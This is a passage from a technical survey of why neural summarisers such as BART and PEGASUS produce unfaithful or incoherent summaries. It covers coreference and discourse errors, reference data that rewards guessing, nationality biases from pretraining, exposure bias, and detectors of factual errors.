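Summaries of legal documents need a similar separation. Suppose a contract sets no notice period and a summary gives the one the law would impose. The figure may be correct, but a reader would think the parties had agreed to it. The summary would have to present the figure as a rule of law, with its source and date, not as a term of the contract.

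## Where do the summaries become incoherent or mix up their topics?

Most of the errors described so far occur within a single statement. Others arise when individually accurate statements combine into something confusing or false. A summary is coherent if its sentences build on one another to form an organised account of a topic.

A coherent summary can still be unfaithful. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* includes an article about a panda cub making its public debut in a five-minute live stream. When decoding rules forced the model to rephrase heavily, it wrote that the cub "was born Wednesday" and that the live-streamed birth took five minutes, although the article describes no birth.

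### Errors between sentences

Pagnoni and colleagues also used their vaccine passage to illustrate coreference errors and discourse link errors. In a coreference error, a pronoun or similar expression refers to the wrong thing or to nothing. One faulty summary goes straight from the approval of the Ebola vaccine to "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely to be ready this year." In the passage, scientists made this prediction, but the summary has not mentioned any.

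In a discourse link error, the connection between statements is wrong. In the source passage, scientists sequenced the virus's DNA, identified possible vaccines and then ran successful trials. The faulty summary reverses the first and last steps, so that scientists "show successful human trials, then sequence the DNA of the virus".

On CNN/DailyMail, pretraining mainly reduced errors within single statements. Coreference and link errors therefore make up a larger share of errors in BART and BERTSum summaries than in those from older systems. The total number of faulty summaries fell, so the larger share does not mean that pretraining made these errors more common. XSum's one-sentence summaries had no errors of these two types.

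Copying whole sentences does not prevent the problem either. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people check 1,600 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles by 16 extractive systems, and 30.3% had at least one of these problems:

| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A reference with no clear antecedent | 15.4% |
| A connection to something missing, such as an opening "But" | 10.7% |
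| A reference to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| A false connection between statements | 1.1% |
| Misleading in some other way | 4.9% |

One article described an Indian army team's plan to clear rubbish from Mount Everest. A system that copied sentence fragments placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although in the article the climbers died trying to reach the summit. Such plainly false connections and references affected at most 5% of the summaries. More often, information was missing and the reader had to guess it.

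### How experts rated BART

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, asked three experts to rate summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 5. The experts scored coherence for the summary as a whole and fluency for its individual sentences. These are some of the averages:

| | Coherence | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 |
| PEGASUS, pretrained on C4 | 4.16 | 4.91 | 4.88 |
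| First three sentences of the article | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 |
| T5 | 4.00 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.97 |
| Pointer-generator network | 3.29 | 4.65 | 4.79 |
| Reference summaries | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 |
| NEUSUM, an extractive system | 3.22 | 4.98 | 4.90 |

NEUSUM was almost perfectly faithful but less coherent than GPT-2, which was the least faithful system in the table. BART had the highest coherence score, though only slightly higher than that of the article's first three sentences. It was also much more coherent than the reference summaries it was trained on, which are joined bullet points that sometimes end with a link to other news. Pretraining on reordering shuffled sentences is probably not the main reason for BART's coherence, because PEGASUS and T5 were not trained to do this and scored nearly as well. Some of the coherence may come from the articles,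 since all three models copy a lot from them when fine-tuned on this dataset.

Two summaries of a story about a guard at Buckingham Palace show how much the order of sentences matters. In one, the guard slips on a manhole cover, and the next sentence begins "he lost his footing". The experts gave this summary full marks. The other opens with David Meadwell, the tourist who filmed the accident, and continues with "he lost his footing", so the tourist appears to fall. It scored 4.7 for fluency but 2.7 for coherence and 2.0 for faithfulness, partly because it also claims that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover".

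The experts disagreed most about coherence and relevance, even after a second round in which they could see each other's scores. They also seem to have been lenient about faithfulness. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in about a quarter of BART's summaries from the same collection, which seems inconsistent with the experts' average score of 4.94. Automatic measures can't easily replace the experts. *How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?* (2022) reports that the best ones ranked whole systems fairly well but struggled to judge individual summaries.

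### What an error count can miss

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, counted errors in ten systems' summaries of 150 CNN/DailyMail articles. Their scheme, PolyTope, has eight types of error and turns the counts into a score:

score = 100 × (1 − total deductions / number of words)

A critical error counts ten times as much as a minor one, and a major error five times as much. The published scores are consistent with deductions of 5 for a critical error, 2.5 for a major one and 0.5 for a minor one. BART had 112 critical, 140 major and 2 minor errors in roughly 8,500 words, so its deductions total 911 and its score is about 89.3. Its published score is 89.37, the best of the ten systems. The reference summaries scored 96.41.

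Almost all of BART's errors were in its choice of content. It included 135 unnecessary pieces of information and omitted 115 important ones, or nearly one of each per summary. The annotators found only two repetitions, two intrinsic hallucinations and no extrinsic ones. But Cao and Wang found faithfulness errors in 37 of 150 BART summaries from the same dataset, so PolyTope's annotators probably missed or excused many such errors.

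None of the eight error types covers the links between sentences. An annotator could record the omission of an important sentence, but had no label for a pronoun that the omission left unclear. The low error count is therefore weak evidence that BART's summaries are coherent.

### Longer stories

A three-sentence news summary leaves little room for incoherence. *SNaC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) studied book and film summaries of about 35 or 40 sentences. Three crowd workers marked the errors in each of 150 summaries. A system based on BART generated 40 of these from film scripts, and two versions of a GPT-3 model generated the rest from books.

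On average, a summary contained about 30 coherence errors, but the paper gives no separate average for BART. The workers marked about 2,800 spans in BART's 40 summaries, or 70 per summary, but this figure counts an error once for each worker who marked it and appears to include language errors such as repetition. Language errors made up a larger share of the total for BART than for the larger GPT-3 model.

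The most common coherence errors were characters who appear without introduction, references to events that the summary has not mentioned, and abrupt changes of scene. In one book summary, a painter named Fenwick borrows money from a Mr Morrison. Later he writes to Mrs Morrison about "her husband's suicide", which the summary has not mentioned before. A summary of *A Tale of Two Cities* describes Miss Manette planning a journey to France, then jumps to a courtroom where a "Mr. Darnay", who has not been introduced, is on trial. His friend then testifies against him, and he is acquitted.

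These errors seem to come from compressing a long plot. When Goyal and colleagues had a GPT-3 model continue three stories from their opening sentences, it repeated itself but rarely introduced people or events without explanation. Unlike a writer of new fiction, who can leave things out, a summariser has to fit important events from the whole book into very little space.

ROUGE is almost useless for finding such problems. When Goyal and colleagues shuffled the sentences in the larger GPT-3 model's summaries, ROUGE-1 stayed at 41.9 and ROUGE-2 at 11.0. Only ROUGE-L, which depends on word order, fell slightly, from 17.1 to 15.6.

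### Several documents at once

With several sources, a model can also confuse their subjects. Johner, Jana and Biemann (2021), in *Error Analysis of using BART for Multi-Document Summarization*, fine-tuned BART separately on three datasets. CNN/DailyMail has one article per summary, and Multi-News has two to ten. The German dataset auto-hMDS pairs 2,210 summaries from Wikipedia with an average of 4.7 web documents each. Johner and colleagues joined the documents for each summary into one input. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

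| | BART without fine-tuning | BART with fine-tuning | Best system used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 26.0 | 42.2 | 42.1 |
| Multi-News | 30.7 | 40.6 | 43.9 |
| auto-hMDS, 100-word summaries | 28.5 | 38.4 | 29.8 |
| auto-hMDS, 200-word summaries | 20.8 | 30.2 | 25.5 |

The German scores were the best yet on that dataset, even though BART's pretraining text was English. Johner and colleagues read a random sample of 50 summaries and found invented facts in at least 4, all of them otherwise coherent. They give few details of this check, and 4 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%.

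One of the Multi-News summaries is about the actor Pierce Brosnan, who sold his painting of Bob Dylan for $1.4 million. It describes Dylan as "the singer, who died in 2013". Dylan did not die in 2013, but nothing else in the sentence would make a reader suspect an error. The summary's ROUGE-1 score was 67.6, far above the model's average.

A German summary of US president Andrew Johnson's life gives his date of birth as 29 December 1808 and his date of death as 15 April 1865. Johner and colleagues list the date and place of birth as invented. Both are correct, although they may have been missing from the sources. The date of death is wrong, because Johnson lived until 1875. Abraham Lincoln died on 15 April 1865 and Johnson succeeded him, so BART probably gave Johnson the date of Lincoln's death.

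The clearest confusion of topics is in a German summary that should have been about the Palace of Westminster. It begins with two sentences about the coronations and construction of Westminster Abbey, then describes "der Palast" (the palace) as a royal residence until 1529 that now houses Parliament. A reader would conclude that the abbey and the palace are the same building. Johner and colleagues attribute the mistake to the source text, which also mentioned related buildings. This summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 75.8, about twice the average for German summaries of 100 words.

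### Is BART "highly abstractive"?

Johner and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of copied words. It averaged over 94% for the fine-tuned models, higher than for the reference summaries. They say this is contrary to the BART paper, in which Lewis and colleagues called the model's output "highly abstractive, with few phrases copied from the input".

The two findings are compatible because they concern different versions of BART. Lewis and colleagues described the version fine-tuned on XSum, which wrote the coral summary. Johner and colleagues used three datasets whose reference summaries copy heavily. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* reports that BART scored 17.6% after fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail and 37.0% after fine-tuning on Multi-News, on a scale where 0% means pure copying.

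### How cut and joined inputs contribute

BART reads at most 1,024 tokens, so it often summarises an incomplete source. For *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, annotators found where the content of reference summaries appears in the original scientific papers and government reports. A model that reads only about the first 1,000 tokens misses about 80% of this content, compared with about 40% at 4,000 tokens and 20% at 8,000. Truncation can also remove the passage that introduces a person or explains an event.

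Each additional 1,000 tokens of input raised the share of faithful sentences in BART's summaries of scientific papers by about two percentage points. The gain on government reports was about one point and could be due to chance.

Another approach is to select important sentences from the whole document and give the model only those. The same study tested an idealised version, which chose the sentences that overlapped most with the reference summary. With about 1,000 tokens of selected text, BART's ROUGE-1 on scientific papers rose from 43.8 to 50.4. But models given selected sentences were often less faithful than models given the start of the document, probably because the selected sentences do not follow on from one another and the model has to infer how they are connected. Zhang, Wan and Bansal found a similar pattern in extractive summaries. The two systems that chose text to maximise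 ROUGE produced summaries with the most problems, while summaries made up of the article's first three sentences had the fewest.

Joining several documents into one input combines both difficulties. The sources for a Multi-News summary average about 2,100 words, more than the standard BART can take as input, and Johner and colleagues do not explain how they handled the excess. The text that does fit is a series of documents by different writers, and "the president" or "the palace" may refer to something different in each one.

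*DynE* (Hokamp, Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues, 2020) runs BART on each article separately instead of joining them, averages the predictions for the next token, and adds the chosen token to a single shared summary. In one example, the input included an unrelated article, but the summary stayed on topic because the other articles outweighed it. On WCEP, using five articles instead of one raised ROUGE-1 from 32.8 to 35.4. On Multi-News, the same change lowered the score from 43.9 to 43.2, possibly because some groups contain one article that closely resembles the reference summary. Averaging works best when the articles largely repeat each other, since a detail found in only one of them may be left out of the summary. It would not necessarily have prevented the Westminster error, because a single document can discuss both buildings.

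Large language models have also had trouble with multiple sources. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) tested five of them on sets of news articles and conversations. On average, up to 75% of a summary's content was hallucinated, and hallucinations were more likely towards its end.

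## Why do the models add unsupported content?

The same pretrained BART was about ten times as likely to write an unsupported name after fine-tuning on XSum as after fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail. The fine-tuning examples must therefore explain much of the problem, but pretraining and the training procedure may contribute too.

### Reference summaries that reward guessing

*Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from XSum. The article begins "Archibald, 22, dominated the event" and goes on to the riders who came second and third, but it never names the event. The reference summary adds that her first name is Katie and that she won the omnium at the European track championships in Paris.

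During fine-tuning, the loss rewards BART for predicting "Paris" anyway. Suppose that in sentences like this one, journalists write "London" 40% of the time, "Paris" 30% and "Berlin" 30%, and that nothing in the articles reveals which. Leaving label smoothing aside, the model's average loss at this token is

−(0.4 log P(London) + 0.3 log P(Paris) + 0.3 log P(Berlin))

The loss is lowest, at 1.09, when the model's probabilities match how often the journalists wrote each place name. With greedy decoding, such a model writes "London" every time and is wrong in 60% of cases. It has also learned to put a place name at this point in the sentence, because tending to leave it out would give the reference summaries a lower probability and so raise the loss.

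Maynez and colleagues found unsupported words in 76.9% of the reference summaries in XSum's test set. Guo and colleagues ran three automatic detectors on the much larger training sets and removed every article-summary pair that any detector placed in its worst 25%, which left 58% of XSum and 54% of CNN/DailyMail.

These figures do not show how much of the data is wrong. Each detector's cut-off removes the worst-scoring 25% of pairs, so the method discards at least a quarter of any dataset, even one without errors. If all three detectors flagged the same pairs, 75% would remain, and if their results were independent, 0.75³, or about 42%, would remain. The method removed more of CNN/DailyMail than of XSum, although all three detectors gave CNN/DailyMail much better scores for faithfulness.

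The more useful result is what happened when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of BART on the remaining XSum pairs. For comparison, they also used the full dataset and a random selection of the same size. DAE and BARTScore are two of the detectors, and higher scores are better on both:

| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | DAE | BARTScore | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of XSum | 204,045 | 0.420 | −2.452 | 21.78 |
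| Filtered | 118,427 | 0.447 | −2.383 | 21.50 |
| Random selection | 118,427 | 0.413 | −2.386 | 20.27 |

Filtering improved the DAE score, and DAE was the best of the three detectors at finding details that are missing from the article. But on BARTScore, the random selection did almost as well as the filtered one, even though it presumably had the same proportion of bad references as the full dataset. The same detectors were used to filter the data and score the results, and nobody checked the summaries by hand. This is modest evidence that bad references cause hallucination.

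The training experiment by Cao, Dong and Cheung gives similar support. They penalised BART for imitating entities in the reference summaries that their classifier judged false, and the same classifier then judged a larger share of the entities in BART's output to be true. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) likewise showed that particular patterns of noise in the training data can produce particular kinds of hallucination, such as output unrelated to the source.

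Models might also amplify the hallucinations in their training data. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) cites a study that found hallucinations more often in dialogue systems' output than in their training data. On XSum, Maynez and colleagues found that models made clearly more errors than the reference summaries only for intrinsic errors, so imitation explains those errors poorly.

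### Copying comes first, unsupported details later

Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, examined BART and PEGASUS at ten points during fine-tuning. At each point the models summarised 800 articles from each of three datasets: XSum, CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum, a collection of broadcast interviews. Goyal and colleagues measured how much wording the summaries shared with the articles, and used a detector to estimate how many summary sentences were unfaithful.

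BART and PEGASUS both copied heavily at first. On XSum, BART reached the reference summaries' level of rephrasing after only 10% of its training, and PEGASUS after about 30%. The amount of rephrasing then levelled off, but BART's ROUGE-1 score kept rising, from 41.9 at the 10% mark to 44.7 at the end.

Goyal and colleagues found that faithfulness on XSum gradually worsened during training, though they had expected it to improve. The decline continued after the amount of rephrasing had stopped changing, so a detector mistaking unfamiliar wording for errors would not explain it. More likely, the later stages of training taught the models to add the kinds of detail that BBC journalists add. Such details raise ROUGE scores when the models guess them correctly.

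The probabilities that BART gave individual words during training support this account. For an article about a suspect package at a political office in Belfast, BART soon learned to predict "package", which is in the article, but learned "Party" much later. The article does not contain "Party", which is presumably part of the name "Alliance Party". In general, BART gave unsupported words in the reference summaries a lower probability than supported ones throughout training. Goyal and colleagues used this difference to leave words that seemed unsupported out of the loss.

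Another reference summary describes "Bristol flanker Jack Lam" signing a new two-year contract until 2018, but the article doesn't include Lam's first name or position. BART assigned a low probability to "Jack", "2018" and "flank", the first part of "flanker", but a high probability to "er" once "flank" was in place. A model therefore needs to generate only one unlikely token to produce a whole unsupported word.

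The order of learning may also explain the odd result for the random selection of XSum pairs. Guo and colleagues used a software package's default settings, under which training on a smaller dataset normally takes fewer steps. If errors increase late in training, stopping earlier would reduce them without filtering.

On CNN/DailyMail, BART's copying levelled off after 30% of training and PEGASUS's after 60%, both well above the level in the reference summaries. Goyal and colleagues compared the probabilities BART gave to the quarter of training summaries that overlap most with their articles and the quarter that overlap least. The high-overlap summaries got much higher probabilities on CNN/DailyMail, but the two groups got nearly the same probabilities on XSum. The models rely on copying when the training data has many easy, copied examples, and this also keeps their summaries more faithful.

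### Summaries that hardly need the article

Some reference summaries are easy to predict without reading the article. In XSum, 0.5% of them, or roughly 1,000 in the training set, begin with "in our series of letters from African journalists". Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, found that BART had memorised this phrase. It may also explain why the XSum version of BART kept naming Farai Sevenzo in summaries of unrelated news, since he is one of the journalists who have written for the BBC.

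To find out how often BART depends on the article, Xu and Durrett compared its probabilities for each next token with those of two other models. One was the fine-tuned BART with no article, and the other was the pretrained BART, which received only the summary so far. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q as

D = Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where i runs over the vocabulary. The distance is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common. On XSum, the tokens divided as follows:

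| Which models come close to the full model without the article? | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Neither | 69.6% |
| Both | 17.6% |
| Only the pretrained model | 2.5% |
| Only the fine-tuned model | 2.1% |
| Unclear | about 8% |

Most of the tokens that both models predicted are harmless, such as "of", or "Khan" after "Sadiq". The table does not show how many tokens are unsupported. BART can depend heavily on the article and still misstate it. For example, in one article the rider Charlotte Dujardin announces that her horse Valegro will retire after the Rio Olympics, but BART combined two sentences and wrote that Dujardin would retire.

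Song, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Model Intrinsic Features of Fine-tuning based Text Summarization Models for Factual Consistency*, tested whether predictable references make BART less faithful. (They are not the group that developed MASS.) They trained GPT-2 on XSum's reference summaries alone and BART on the articles and summaries together. For each summary y with n tokens and its article x, they computed two losses:

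L_U = −(1/n) Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), from GPT-2

L_C = −(1/n) Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x), from BART

The difference L_U − L_C shows how much the article helps. If GPT-2 typically gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 and BART gives it 0.3, the difference is log 3, or about 1.1.

Song and colleagues then divided XSum's training set in half by this difference and fine-tuned a new BART on each half. The BART trained on pairs where the article helped most scored 21.40 on QuestEval, a faithfulness measure based on questions and answers, and the other scored 20.77. With eight training runs per half, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small and comes from an automatic measure. The same split made almost no difference on CNN/DailyMail (46.21 and 46.15).

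One article, for example, describes a new academy in Cheltenham that teaches lightsaber combat to six pupils. The model trained on the more informative pairs wrote that a martial artist had opened an academy there to teach people to "fight like a Jedi". The model trained on the less informative pairs generated advice for *Star Wars* fans to "think twice before taking up lightsaber combat", which has no basis in the article.

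In another test, Song and colleagues gave BART the beginning of a summary and the wrong article. The summary quoted a businessman whose instructions were to "make us a lot of money", while the article was about birds called bee-eaters. The XSum version's top five predictions for the last word were honey, bread, tea, coffee and money. "Honey" shows some influence from the article, but the others come from the unfinished sentence.

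Song and colleagues conclude that the XSum version pays less attention to the article than the CNN/DailyMail version does. Their figures support this only weakly. They measured the average probability of important words in the summaries of a third dataset, first with the right article and then with a wrong one:

| | Right article | Wrong article |
|---|---|---|
| Copied summaries, CNN/DailyMail version | 0.775 | 0.085 |
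| Copied summaries, XSum version | 0.600 | 0.083 |
| Rephrased summaries, CNN/DailyMail version | 0.222 | 0.058 |
| Rephrased summaries, XSum version | 0.198 | 0.057 |

The two versions did almost equally badly when given the wrong article. They differed mainly when given the right one, where the CNN/DailyMail version was better at predicting copied text, as expected from its training.

The choice of loss matters too. The ordinary loss raises the probability of the reference summary but never identifies any particular alternative as false. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for a deliberately corrupted summary y′:

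−(1/n) Σₜ log(1 − P(y′ₜ | y′₁, …, y′ₜ₋₁, x))

A wrong token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.1. For copied summaries with the wrong article, this training reduced the XSum version's average probability from 0.083 to 0.024, but it also reduced the probability with the right article from 0.600 to 0.391. Contrastive training, the method used in CLIFF, reduced them less, to 0.073 and 0.549 respectively. Song and colleagues relied on Cao and Wang's evaluation of these models' faithfulness rather than measuring it again. In that evaluation, contrastive training performed best and the ordinary loss worst.

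### Associations from pretraining

*Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) states the common view that hallucinations usually come from facts a model learned in pretraining. The best evidence for this concerns names and nationalities.

In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) collected the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies, each of which states the person's nationality. They replaced the person's name with one from another country and left everything else unchanged. In one example, the French sprinter Antoine Richard became Naoki Tsukahara, but the text still called him "a former athlete from France". BART, fine-tuned on XSum, wrote that Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

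Ladhak and colleagues counted a summary as an error if it gave the nationality suggested by the new name instead of the one in the text. They also tested the pretrained models before any fine-tuning, by asking them to complete sentences of the form "[Name] is a citizen of …":

| Origin of the inserted name | BART, errors in summaries | PEGASUS, errors in summaries | BART, country guessed from name | PEGASUS, country guessed from name |
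|---|---|---|---|---|
| America | 2.83% | 0.62% | 14.33% | 12.33% |
| Europe | 13.08% | 1.37% | 54.50% | 18.50% |
| Asia | 27.10% | 4.57% | 71.20% | 44.00% |
| Africa | 3.66% | 1.60% | 35.33% | 15.67% |

The errors depended on the context as well as the name. European names led to errors in 21% of Asian and African biographies but in only 6% of European and American ones, where "American" covers North and South America and the Caribbean.

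The more easily a pretrained model could guess a country from a name, the more errors it tended to make with that country's names after fine-tuning. The rank correlation across countries was 0.81 for PEGASUS. For BART, the paper gives 0.83 in its text and 0.80 in its chart. BART guessed the country for over a third of the African names but rarely made errors with them, so the relationship is not proportional.

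BART might have memorised the Wikipedia pages of the people whose names were inserted, so Ladhak and colleagues repeated the test with names from another source. The error rates were 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese names, but only 4% for German names and 2% for French names. BART therefore seems to respond to the type of name and not just to famous individuals.

PEGASUS made far fewer errors, probably in part because it copied more. Its copied fragments had an average density of 8.5 tokens, compared with 2.0 for BART, and a model that copies "a former athlete from France" gets the nationality right. PEGASUS also had generally weaker associations between names and countries, so the comparison does not show how much each factor reduced errors.

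The reference summaries alone can't easily explain these errors. A BBC journalist may add a nationality that the rest of the article omits, but here the article states the nationality and BART changes it. Ladhak and colleagues also fine-tuned BART on CNN/DailyMail and on a *New York Times* dataset. The overall error rates fell, but the correlation with the pretrained associations remained (0.91 and 0.94). In this test, fine-tuning affected how often BART made such errors, while pretraining seems to have influenced which nationalities it got wrong. Pretraining is the most likely source of the associations because the pattern was the same after fine-tuning on each of the three datasets, although a correlation cannot prove where they began.

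The models also seem to take some names from pretraining. In Xu and Durrett's test on XSum, proper nouns made up 37% of the tokens that only the pretrained model predicted, compared with 14% of all tokens. Some of these predictions may come from memorised news. On CNN/DailyMail, without the article as input, the pretrained BART gave "Jenner" a probability of 0.99 after "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie". Xu and Durrett found that at least 4.5% of CNN/DailyMail's test examples appear in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages used for pretraining.

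Cao, Dong and Cheung traced many of BART's true additions to XSum's training examples, so pretraining is not the only source of outside knowledge. A single sentence can contain both true and false additions. For an article about a mountain biker, BART wrote that "Britain's Laura Atherton has won the UCI Mountain Bike World Cup". Xu and Durrett point out that "UCI", the sport's governing body, was not in the input. That addition is correct, but the rider's first name is Rachel, not Laura.

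### Weakening the associations

If ordinary fine-tuning causes these associations to appear in summaries, training fewer parameters might prevent some of them. Ladhak and colleagues tested this with adapters, small additional layers that are trained while the original network stays fixed. The overall error rate fell from 12.87% to 6.71%, and ROUGE-L fell from 36.4 to 35.1. Training only the decoder's last layer reduced the error rate further, to 4.55%, but ROUGE-L fell to 32.6 and the summaries copied more from the source text.

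Neither method changed the basic pattern. With adapters, the error rate was still 12.76% for Asian names and 8.14% for European names, but about 2% or less for American and African names. Ladhak and colleagues suggest that removing the imbalance may require changes to pretraining. They do not establish why Asian names produce so many errors. Pretraining text may describe Asian people in more stereotyped ways, and Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese names also indicate a single country more clearly than English or Swahili names do.

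Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, try to make BART less sensitive to small changes in its input, such as a different name. During fine-tuning, the encoder produces its usual numbers e for an article. The program then shifts each number slightly in the direction that increases the loss L:

e′ = e + ε · sign(∂L/∂e)

If ε is 0.01, each number with a positive slope rises by 0.01 and each number with a negative slope falls by 0.01. Training the decoder to produce the reference summary from these altered numbers makes the model less sensitive to such changes.

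| Fine-tuned on XSum | ROUGE-1 | Errors, Asian names | Errors, European names | Errors, all names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 43.45 | 13.41% | 7.55% | 5.61% |
| BART with extra paraphrased articles | 41.91 | 8.69% | 4.75% | 3.96% |
| BART with AdvSumm | 40.02 | 4.42% | 1.96% | 1.76% |
| Flan-T5 | 39.99 | 2.39% | 0.57% | 0.76% |
| Flan-T5 with AdvSumm | 37.86 | 2.33% | 0.38% | 0.72% |

AdvSumm cut BART's errors by more than two-thirds but lowered its ROUGE score by 3.4 points. Some of the reduction in errors could come from summaries that leave out nationality, and so contain no errors about it. Asian names still caused the most errors. Gupta and colleagues' ordinary BART had less than half the error rate that Ladhak and colleagues reported, so results from the two papers are not directly comparable.

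Flan-T5 is a version of T5 with further training on following instructions, and it made few nationality errors even without AdvSumm. Gupta and colleagues credit the additional training. That is plausible but untested, because they did not compare Flan-T5 with the original T5 or measure its associations between names and countries. A model that makes few nationality errors can still invent other facts. In a separate test on political news, AdvSumm's summary of a church shooting in Texas reported that three people were wounded, although the article mentioned no such injuries.

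### Training on correct text, writing from its own

During training with teacher forcing, the decoder predicts each word from the correct preceding words, but when it writes a summary, it has to continue from its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and some blame it for hallucinations. A decoder trained only to continue correct text may rely too much on what it has just written and too little on the source.

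The main evidence comes from translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English models on medical text and tested them on medical text and four other kinds, including film subtitles and the Koran. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. One model translated a line from the Koran, a warning not to listen to those who deny the truth, as "Do not drive or use machines", which sounds like a medicine leaflet.

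To reduce the mismatch, Wang and Sennrich used minimum risk training. The model writes several translations ỹ of a sentence x, and a program scores how far each one is from the human translation y. Training then minimises the expected distance:

R(θ) = Σ P(ỹ | x; θ) Δ(ỹ, y)

where the sum runs over the sampled translations, four per sentence in this case. Suppose there are only two, a good one with a distance of 0.3 and a probability of 0.6, and a hallucination with a distance of 1 and a probability of 0.4. The expected distance is 0.58. Shifting 0.1 of the probability to the good translation lowers it to 0.51.

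The ordinary models hallucinated in only 1% to 2% of their translations of medical text, but in 33% to 35% of their translations of unfamiliar kinds of text. Minimum risk training reduced the rate on unfamiliar text to 26% to 29%.

Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities of correct translations with those of random medical sentences. On unfamiliar text, the ordinary model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability for only the first few words. After that, the two probabilities were similar, so a translation that began badly had little chance of recovering. This helps explain why a wider beam search increased hallucination. With label smoothing, the ordinary model hallucinated in 27% of translations with one beam, 33% with four and 39% with 50. A wider search keeps more translations that begin badly, and some of them end up with the highest total probability.

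*BRIDO* (2025), which presents a training method for summarisers, cites Wang and Sennrich for the claim that exposure bias is "a major source of hallucination", but they conclude only that it is partly to blame. Most of the hallucinations remained after minimum risk training. Besides changing the source of the preceding words, that method scores whole translations instead of single tokens, which alone could account for some of the improvement. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) calls the connection "tentative" and notes that the evidence comes from translation.

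Exposure bias also fits the summarisation results poorly. The translation models hallucinated mainly on unfamiliar text, but BART makes errors in about two-thirds of its XSum summaries, even though they summarise the same kind of BBC article that it trained on. Exposure bias should also do more damage in longer outputs, because mistakes can build up over more words. CNN/DailyMail summaries are more than twice as long as XSum's but contain far fewer errors, even though both versions of BART learned from correct preceding text. Exposure bias may make an existing error worse, but it cannot explain the gap between the datasets.

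### Does infilling teach models to invent?

Pretraining may be another cause. In text infilling, BART often has to predict words that the remaining text does not determine, and PEGASUS has to generate whole missing sentences. Both models are trained to produce plausible details without enough evidence, because correct guesses lower the loss. They may continue to do this when they summarise.

Results on XSum count against the idea that pretraining a model to guess missing words makes it less faithful overall. Maynez et al. and Pagnoni et al. both found errors in fewer of the summaries by BERTS2S than in those by the same network without pretraining. BERTS2S started from BERT, which learned by filling in masked words. But BERT predicts masked words separately and does not write out whole spans as BART does, so these results do not test infilling itself.

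The fine-tuning results also count against the hypothesis. BART and PEGASUS copied at first, and their errors on XSum increased as training continued. If pretraining had left them with a general tendency to invent content, errors should have been common from the start, and PEGASUS should have been less faithful than BART because it was pretrained to generate whole sentences. In the human evaluations, PEGASUS had lower error rates than BART on both news datasets, although the difference on XSum could be due to chance.

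A weaper version of the hypothesis could still be true. Infilling may have given BART the ability to invent missing text, which it uses only when fine-tuning rewards it. In pretraining, BART learned to copy text that was intact and to invent text only where some was missing. An XSum article looks intact, but its opening sentence has been removed, and fine-tuning rewards the model for restoring it. This explanation would fit both BART's early copying and its later guessing.

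To test this, researchers could pretrain identical networks on text corrupted in different ways, fine-tune them on the same articles, and have people check the summaries for unsupported content. Lewis and colleagues trained such models for the original BART paper, including one pretrained on text infilling and another only on token deletion, but they compared them on perplexity, which does not measure faithfulness.

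## Can software detect the errors?

Checking a summary by hand means reading the whole article, so researchers have built detectors, programs that compare a summary with its source and score or label it for faithfulness. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) tested nine of them on summaries by BART, PEGASUS and T5. The best reached a balanced accuracy of about 70%. This measure is

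balanced accuracy = ½ × ( TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP) )

where TP is the number of faithful summaries that the detector accepts, FN the faithful ones it rejects, TN the unfaithful ones it rejects and FP the unfaithful ones it accepts. Guessing scores 50%. So does a program that accepts everything, even if 90% of the summaries are faithful.

BART's statement that the coral study appeared "in the journal Science" is a useful test case because it is fluent and plausible but missing from the article. The detectors' verdicts below are inferred from how each one works, not from tests.

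### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first, if true, makes the second true. Most learn this from pairs of single sentences. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, found that such a classifier scored only 51.5% on sentences from summaries. They built FactCC, which learns from artificial errors instead:

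1. A program picks a sentence from a CNN/DailyMail article. The original sentence serves as a faithful claim, and so does a paraphrase that the program makes by translating it into another language and back.
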